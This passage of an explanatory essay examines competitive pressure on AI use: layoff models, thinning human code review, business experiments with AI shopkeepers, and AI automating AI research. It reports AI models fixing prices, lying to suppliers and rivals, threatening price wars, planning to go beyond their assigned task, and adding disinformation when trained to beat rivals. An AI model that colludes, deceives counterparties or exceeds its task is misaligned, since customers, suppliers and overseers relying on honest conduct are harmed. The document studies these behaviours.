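Bargaining between a firm and its workers fails because most of the damage falls on rival firms, which take no part in the bargaining. An agreement among all seven firms has the same weakness as the two firms' promise to keep oversight, and members can't easily see how much work the others have automated. The tax succeeds because it charges each firm for the 0.30 in sales that its rivals lose. A government would still have to measure automation inside firms and deal with those that moved abroad to avoid the tax.

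### Lost customers and lost control

The model's main weakness is its measure of harm. In the basic version, the firms produce exactly as much as before and weaker demand lowers the price, so people still consume everything the firms make. Workers who lose their pay are worse off, but a fall in everybody's money income overstates the damage when prices are falling too. The paper partly concedes this, noting that where AI raises output, its measure understates what consumers gain from cheaper goods.

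The basic version of the model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' product. If they spend half, each firm automates 61 jobs instead of 65, so the problem shrinks only a little. But the model covers only one industry, and money that owners spend elsewhere still pays wages. The paper argues that adding more industries would make things worse, because layoffs in one reduce sales in all of them. That depends on how much of the money saved is spent or invested, which can't be determined from a model of one industry.

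The model is useful to the arms-race argument mainly because it has the same structure as the example of two firms that drop oversight, but its penalty for restraint is mild. A firm that stops after automating 35 jobs while the others automate 65 loses 2.9 units but keeps its customers, and it goes out of business only if its profits were already small.

The harm in the model, however, is lost demand. Every AI system does what its owner wants, firms have no human checks they could drop, and no system does research on AI. If a government introduced the tax, the firms would pay it and hire people again, whereas the companies in Critch's production web could ignore such a government. The model doesn't show how firms that pay the tax could become firms that can ignore a government.

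### Faster coding and thinner review

The model assumes that AI saves money. Software development is a good test of this because AI has gone further there than in most other work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of AI tools, up to autonomous coding agents, recorded 180% more changes to code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Developers also launched more apps on four large app marketplaces, but the total use of newly launched apps did not increase.

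Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that people still perform, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally at some stage of the work, doubling the AI output raises the result by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. Their data do not cover software that companies write for internal use, where the gains may differ.

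These numbers weaken the premise that automation pays, at least for now, but strengthen the premise that oversight is costly. If human review holds a firm back, the firm gains little from a faster coding tool but could gain a lot by removing the review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of finished code changes per engineer within a year. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. After allowing for firm-wide trends, the researchers estimated the gain from AI at 46%. They regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. In code repositories created before 2022, the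 gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The number of changes roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But the rate of undone changes doesn't capture security holes or faults that appear months later.

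The company's target counted finished changes, and people could not read them fast enough, so the company had the work bypass them. Nobody needed to decide that oversight was a waste of time. Proponents of the arms-race argument expect oversight to shrink in this way under pressure from rivals. Here an ambitious internal target was enough, and He and colleagues give no sign that a rival forced the company to act.

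### Wide use and flat profits

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share that do grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. In November, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function, so the earlier and later figures aren't directly comparable. Under the new wording, the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). TechInformed cites a government working paper that puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

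Few of these firms use AI mainly to replace people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of the firms using AI said they used it only to help staff with their tasks. Of the firms that had handed tasks over to AI entirely, 71% had handed over only a small number. About 117,000 businesses took part, but that was only one in ten of those asked, and firms interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Big employers are more likely to use AI. The paper reports that the 18% of firms that used it around the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment.

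The effect on profit is harder to find. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, carried out in May and June. Among those whose organisations used AI, 44% said it had moved beyond trials and was spreading across the organisation, up from 38% a year before. Eight in ten respondents said AI made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to operating profit. In McKinsey's previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), the figure was 39%. About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of their organisation's profit to AI and called its effect significant. These are estimates by employees, mostly senior ones, and McKinsey sells advice on how to use AI, so it has little reason to play down the benefits.

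Profits can stay flat even when firms are better off adopting AI than refusing it. If every firm in a market cuts its costs and then its prices, customers receive the gain and profits stay the same, but a firm that had refused to adopt would have lost out. To tell whether AI produced no gain or competition passed the gain to customers, researchers would need to compare adopters with similar firms in the same market that waited. *The AI Layoff Trap* proposes a different test for its theory, falling profits during mass layoffs, and acknowledges that AI has not yet displaced enough workers for that test.

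### Do firms that wait lose their customers?

The premise is that firms that hold back on AI lose sales, but most of this evidence is about use and output. Roughly four in five US firms report no use of AI and are still in business. That is weak evidence against the premise, because many of them are in industries where AI can do little, and the technology has been useful for only a short time. It is also unclear why large companies are ahead. In McKinsey's survey, 54% of respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion said they were spreading AI across the organisation, against a third at smaller ones. AI may help firms grow, or large firms may find it easier to pay for.

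The signs of lost business are more direct for software sellers. Nearly a third of the survey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. The seller then loses the sale to its own customer rather than to an automated rival. It may have to use AI to lower its prices, but the customer still may not come back.

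Other findings suggest that firms can still decline to use more AI. One in five respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. A manager who expected to lose the market by falling behind would be more likely to pay those costs, which can rise quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

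Job cuts are harder to reverse than a software subscription. *The AI Layoff Trap* treats automation as largely irreversible, and gives this as one reason that firms probably could not punish each other for cheating on an agreement. "Largely irreversible" seems too strong for office work, where a company can cancel the software and advertise the jobs again, though some of the people who knew the work will have left. When a company does reverse a cut, it shows that replacing those workers did not pay. Whether restraint is safe depends particularly on whether the company then keeps its customers while paying the extra staff.

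### Cuts that managers expect

The replacement of staff looks further advanced in company announcements than in the surveys. Besides Block, *The AI Layoff Trap* cites Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents, and more than 100,000 technology-industry layoffs in 2025, over half of which had AI as a main stated reason. The companies themselves give these reasons, and investors would probably rather hear that a firm has become more efficient than that it hired too many people or that its sales are weak. The stated reason is therefore poor evidence of what caused the cuts.

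McKinsey's surveys allow a rough comparison of expected and reported staff cuts. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their total staff over the following year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had done so, 8% reported an AI-related increase, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39%, and 60% of respondents expect their organisation to spend more on AI.

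Belief in AI can lead companies to buy AI tools before the tools bring in profits. It can also lead executives to order staff to use them. He and colleagues note that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt the tools. But orders alone seem to achieve little. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output barely moved when the target was announced and rose only as developers gained experience with the tools. The gap between expected and actual job cuts suggests that belief is a much weaker reason for companies to cut staff than to buy software.

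It is also unclear whether the belief is about rivals. McKinsey asked respondents what would happen to their own organisation's staff, and a manager may expect cuts because the company fears a competitor, hopes to lower costs or faces pressure from shareholders. Only the fear of competitors would disappear if they agreed to slow down. Dorsey's forecast that most companies would follow Block runs until February 2027.

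## Experiments in which AI systems run competing businesses

In the surveys and company studies, AI does part of the staff's work and people still run the business. A few experiments since 2025 have put an AI system in charge instead. Most use vending machines, which involve buying stock, setting prices and handling customer complaints on a scale small enough to observe.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

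In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model was told to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It searched the web for products, wrote to wholesalers, set prices and chatted with customers, who were Anthropic staff. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves and secretly played the wholesaler.

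The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. An employee's joke request for a tungsten cube prompted similar requests, and the model bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them below cost. It also gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Around 1 April it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out what had triggered this behaviour.

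Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase, with newer models, better tools and additional shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second AI system as chief executive to pressure the AI shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its executive. Both systems ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, which is a problem for any company hoping to have one AI supervise another.

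A fixed procedure worked better. The shopkeeper had to look up the real cost and waiting time before quoting a price or a delivery date. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes became realistic. This is a small counterexample to the premise that oversight is costly, although Askell and colleagues would expect this kind of check to pay for itself, since it protected the shop rather than outsiders.

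People still approved every purchase and sometimes had to step in. Both AI systems were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such deals. Another employee persuaded the shopkeeper that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and the organisers had to take the post back. Anthropic attributes many of these failures to the models' training to be helpful. Because the shop had no competitor, the experiment could not show how an AI manager behaves under competition.

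### A simulated year with one machine

Andon Labs had already built a simulation of the same business, *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which each task was simple but the models' performance often deteriorated over a long run. In its harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model is told that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

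The sums have risen quickly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Grok 4.7 reached $10,537, compared with $35 for Grok 4.3.

AI systems have done much worse at running real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, they invent businesses and run them on the open internet. The 15 businesses Andon Labs lists, including a printer of funeral programmes, made a total of 12 sales and lost $2,742. In the Vending-Bench simulation, customers already walk past the machine, but a new company has to find its customers. A good Vending-Bench score is therefore little evidence of whether automated management is profitable.

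### Several models at one location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several AI models run competing vending machines. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but each is scored on its own balance. Inc. Russia reports that in a round held in July 2026, the models knew their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. They could complain to management, which noted the complaints but never intervened.

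In that round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched Sol's price the next day, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Cheating benefited Sol for the same reason it benefited the two firms that had promised to keep oversight. Whoever breaks the agreement first takes the customers. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in all, Sol broke two, and the third model, Kimi K3, broke one. Opus 5 also offered its rivals cheap wholesale goods if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused.

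The table compares what five models earned alone and in the Arena. The July balances are approximate and come from TechFeed, a Japanese news site.

| Model | Balance alone | Balance against rivals | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games; lied to suppliers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | Proposed a minimum price and undercut it |
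| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | No collusion; lied to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | No collusion; lied to suppliers |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | No collusion; lied to suppliers and rivals |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it told a supplier that it was paying another supplier $1.00 for a soda that it was buying for $1.35. It had asked for the $1.00 price and not received it, but the supplier it lied to matched that price.

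Conduct has not steadily improved or worsened from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 no longer lied or sought power as its predecessors had, but still fixed prices. In one run it reasoned that nothing in the simulation's rules forbade this, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. When it turned down a cartel, it seemed worried about a penalty rather than about right and wrong. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that some of the misconduct had returned. In further business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by that much about one time in ten. Fable 5's reasoning is harder to attribute to chance. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in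 the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is much clearer. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, though it still lied. Andon Labs does not identify the cause, but two models from one developer, released two months apart, made opposite choices about collusion under the same incentives. So competition does not make collusion inevitable, and a developer can probably train a model not to collude.

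Dishonest models do not reliably win. GPT-6 Astra earned the most on its own and never lied. Fable 5 colluded more than its opponents but finished behind both GPT-5.5, which never agreed to a cartel, and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had done badly in May, but its mistakes included sending about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, charging too much and often leaving its machine mostly empty. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 even when each ran alone, with no rival to fix prices with, so its refusal to collude cannot explain that drop.

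Companies may still choose a dishonest model because it costs less to run. A simulated year costs $810 in computing fees with Astra, the honest model, and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. After those fees, Astra is ahead by only $381 ($14,705 to $14,324), so a manager comparing the two accounts would have little reason to prefer it.

### Models trained to beat a rival

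Vending-Bench tests models that have already been trained. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when models are trained on their success against rivals. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: writing a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign message from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. Another language model played an audience of 20 different characters, who chose between competing versions. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. One of their two methods also trained the model to predict what the audience would say about each version. After training, a separate language model compared the new texts with the source material.

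| Task | Competitive gain | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative increases, so disinformation in the social media posts may still be rare even though it nearly tripled. The more troubling result is that false claims increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

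False claims can spread even when nobody asks for them, as a short calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one pitch in ten contains a false claim, and such a pitch beats a truthful one 60% of the time. If pitches meet in random pairs, 11.8% of the winners contain a false claim. A model trained to write like the winners starts the next round at that share, and after ten rounds the share is about 43%. The training copies everything that winning pitches have in common, including invented product features. An instruction to be truthful has little effect if nobody checks whether the winning pitches are truthful.

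This is Hendrycks's selection argument on a small scale. In the same example, a reviewer could keep pitches with false claims from spreading by rejecting only about 17% of the ones that win. But a company that reviews its pitches loses some sales to a rival that doesn't, at least until customers discover that the rival's claims were false.

The customers in El and Zou's experiment choose after reading a pitch and never discover whether it misled them. They cannot return the product, warn a friend or sue, as real buyers can, and those responses work best against products whose faults show quickly. The experiment is therefore a better guide to markets where buyers learn the truth late or never, such as those for political messages and food supplements. The models were also far smaller than the ones companies now sell. Language models served as both audience and judge, although people checked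 a sample of the judgements.

### Pricing programs that stop competing

Competing automated managers can also hurt customers without saying anything false. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020), simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each round, every program received the previous prices, chose a new one and learned from the resulting profit. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

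The programs still learned to charge high prices. With two sellers, they typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn over ordinary competition. When the economists forced one program to undercut, the other cut its price too, and both prices then rose back over several rounds. This learned retaliation made undercutting unprofitable. Fudenberg and Koh's firms use the same kind of threat to hold each other to a safe pace of development.

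The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error to learn this, too many for any shop to run in a live market. Language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two copies of GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit, and within 300 rounds the copies had settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions raised or lowered those prices. The models' written reasoning suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

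When language models can talk to each other, they make these agreements openly. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which every model tested used the messaging channel to agree on minimum prices and take turns at the profitable trades, though nothing in their instructions hinted at it. The post is a weak source on its own, but it matches what happened in the Arena.

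Collusion is awkward for the arms-race argument, which assumes that competitors cannot agree to hold back. AI managers apparently can agree to do so, at least for a while, without legal or regulatory enforcement. But the agreements they reach are ones that raise their own scores. A joint promise to keep human oversight would also raise profits in the two-firm example, but no experiment has offered AI managers that choice. Their agreements may therefore harm customers as a cartel would, without slowing the race.

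### What a check on these managers would cost

The incentives in all these experiments are narrower than in a real company. Vending-Bench rewards only the bank balance, no court punishes a cartel, and the models often identify the setting as a simulation, so their behaviour may not show how they would act in a real business. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that people can usually tell a game from real life but argues that nobody has shown this of current models, according to Inc. Russia. Andon Labs also has real-world evidence beyond the Anthropic shops. It had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Those machines mostly serve people who know they are part of an experiment, and the sums are small.

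A firm might skip human checks because of their cost. At half a minute per message, a person would need roughly 25 to 50 hours to review the 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run. At $30 an hour, the review would cost $750 to $1,500, or 7 to 14 times what GPT-6 Sol costs for the year. The reviewer would still miss an invented price quote unless they knew the real price.

Software could catch that lie at almost no cost by comparing each price the model mentions with the company's own invoices. The company would lose more by giving up the discount that the lie obtained. Oversight is therefore costly here, as the arms-race argument assumes, because the lie harms the supplier while a firm that ignores it keeps the savings. Suppliers can ask for proof of a rival's quote, which would remove the advantage for every firm.

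The evidence that such systems are hard to control is more limited. The models mostly pursued profit, as instructed, but by means that a decent employer would forbid. Opus 5 went a little beyond its task of running one machine by planning to install a second. In El and Zou's experiment, models made false claims despite instructions to be truthful, so a written rule is not enough. Correction was easier in Anthropic's shop, where the AI executive cancelled the onion contract as soon as someone explained the law. But the executive had no rival waiting to take the deal, and it had far less freedom to act than the AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026.

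## AI that does AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI systems that do AI research, unlike those that run shops, can make their successors more capable. Companies ordinarily speed up development by hiring people, buying chips or doing fewer checks, and their rivals can do the same. If AI systems can do research, a company that builds a better one can also use it to improve its research on the next system before releasing it to customers.

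In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues are less certain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In their models, progress can slow down even after AI takes over all the research, because discoveries become harder to find or because the researchers run short of something else they need.

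### When progress speeds itself up

Let *A* be the quality of AI software. Software that needs half as much computing power to reach the same capability counts as twice as good. Let *R* be the research input, meaning the researchers and the equipment they use. Economists who study innovation often write the growth rate of *A* as

growth rate of *A* = *k* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β),

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra research helps. At λ = 0.6, doubling the research input raises the growth rate by only about 52%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. The exponent β shows how quickly discoveries get harder. At β = 0.5, each doubling of software quality lowers the growth rate by 29% if the research input stays the same.

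While people do the research, better software does not by itself increase *R*, so companies have to keep hiring and buying equipment to maintain the pace. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of those chips. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β).

Progress then accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and each doubling of quality takes about 7% less time than the last. If β is 0.75 instead, the ratio is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% more time.

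Progress just above the threshold looks much like progress just below it at first. Three doublings take 2.8 times as long as the first one alone at a ratio of 1.2, and 3.3 times as long at 0.8. But ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as good, take 7.5 times as long as the first at 1.2 and almost 17 times as long at 0.8. A company could therefore be past the threshold for some time before it could tell from its own records.

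### Estimates of the ratio

If software quality and research input both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues use this relationship to identify the data that would settle the question, and they collect existing estimates. Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and accounts for a third of research input, and computing power accounts for the rest, research input roughly triples every year.

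Estimates of how fast the software improves vary much more. The table shows the ratio each one implies if research input triples. "Pretraining" is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
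| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Some of these ratios imply a process that fizzles out and others imply one that accelerates strongly, so the data do not settle the question. The ratios also leave out the computing power that companies use to run AI researchers, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data. They may be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because in the past better algorithms arrived while companies were training ever larger models.

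Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. A later model by Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adds the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research, the diminishing returns from many researchers working in parallel, and the distance to the limits of what software can achieve. Both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and others published in 2024, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, so the later model does not independently support the earlier conclusion.

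The simple equation also assumes that software twice as good does twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two measurable quantities, the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities and the effect of those capabilities on research. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many separate tests. On their calibration, progress sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, which can write and run code by themselves, the gain per point has been around 9%.

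The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, so progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips today. The 60% figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues call it back-of-the-envelope. They also see evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

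### Computing power and other limits

AI research experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If each new idea still needs a test that takes a lot of computing power, having ten times as many AI researchers with the same chips will mostly lengthen the queue of untested ideas. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for the tests. Economists have tried to measure how many fewer experiments cleverer researchers would need, but the results were inconclusive.

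Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around this bottleneck and a second one, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch. In their summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, they note that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster. This works best if cheap experiments on small models predict what will happen in large ones. The first two rows of the table give some reason to doubt that they do, because efficiency improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. This suggests that some improvements have their full effect only at a scale where testing them is expensive.

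AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training needs 55% of the original computing power. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, the total would fall only to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of fast progress that ends when the process AI can't improve uses most of the remaining computing power. They expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, for example by measuring how fast code runs, and less with designing new kinds of models. Some of the easily checked improvements are also limited. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

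An acceleration could also be limited to a few skills. The loop depends on AI that improves algorithms, and such AI is not necessarily much better at negotiating with suppliers or running a factory. Capabilities inside the AI companies could then rise rapidly while the automated economy in Critch's story remained far off. Such AI could still be dangerous if its skills included breaking into computer systems, which largely involves working with code.

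### Anthropic's figures about itself

Most of what the public knows about the automation of AI research comes from the companies that are automating it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed figures and is fairly open about their faults.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code added to Anthropic's main codebase that its model Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines, however useful or useless |
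| Lines of code added per engineer per day | In the second quarter of 2026, 8 times the 2024 level | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, by Anthropic's own account |
| Output with AI compared with no AI, as estimated by 130 research staff | Median of about 4 times in March 2026 | Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | Claude judges whether Claude succeeded |
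| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3-fold in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026 | Depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the small-model code four times as fast, so Claude is far better than people at this task. But people choose the task, and a computer can check the numerical score. AI would produce a short burst of rapid growth in this kind of work.

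A self-sustaining loop needs systems that can also choose what to work on. To test this, Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

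The 64% win rate comes from moments Anthropic had picked, when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both rates hold generally, the model would make the better choice overall only if researchers took a wrong turn more than two-thirds of the time. The improvement over five months is evidence of progress, but it does not show that Claude has better research judgement than the staff.

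Claude agents have also carried out a whole research project for Anthropic, on the AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured results by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

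*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports on a broader index that Anthropic published in September 2026. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Generous grading alone probably doesn't explain such a steep rise, but the figure doesn't show how important the work is. A company could hand over a quarter of its projects and keep the few that determine how good the next model will be.

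Anthropic answers that decisive ideas matter less than people think. In its view, new designs as significant as the one behind today's language models arrive years apart, and most progress comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If people set the direction and Claude does the rest, each researcher can steer far more work. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw some marketing in Anthropic's account and also a good deal of sincere belief.

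As AI takes over writing code, human checks take up a larger share of the remaining time. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the software firm that He and colleagues studied. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter Anthropic's code. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. The reviewer is a useful addition to human review, but as a replacement it could share the blind spots of the Claude that wrote the code, as the two systems in the office shop did.

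### An outside estimate of the speed-up

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, published the first detailed outside study of how fast Anthropic develops its models. Its researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff and saw the scores of unreleased models and data on training and computing power. They concluded that by October Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

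METR's central estimate, based on Anthropic's own index of test results, is a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall range is 1.3 to 3, to allow for other uncertainties. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considers that share very uncertain. It found that growth in computing power did not explain the change. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that AI working independently might soon contribute more.

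In informal polls, some Anthropic staff reported much larger gains, up to 12 times their normal speed. This does not have to contradict METR. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the other half, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. The polls can show larger gains than the company sees overall because people notice the tasks that have become quick.

METR's estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, on which AI probably improves fastest. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast by comparison. But further automation could soon make the estimate too low.

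Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons may be sincere, but competition still makes it harder for outsiders to see how fast a company is moving, even when the company has invited them in. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

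A near-doubling of the pace of research is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself. A good new tool raises the pace once, to a new steady level. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace keeps rising even if the company adds no staff or chips, but Anthropic was spending more on computing power throughout. The two studies are not fully independent, because Tom Cunningham and one of his co-authors work at METR. On present evidence, AI contributes substantially to AI research, but nobody has shown that progress could keep accelerating without more people and chips.

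### What Anthropic tells investors

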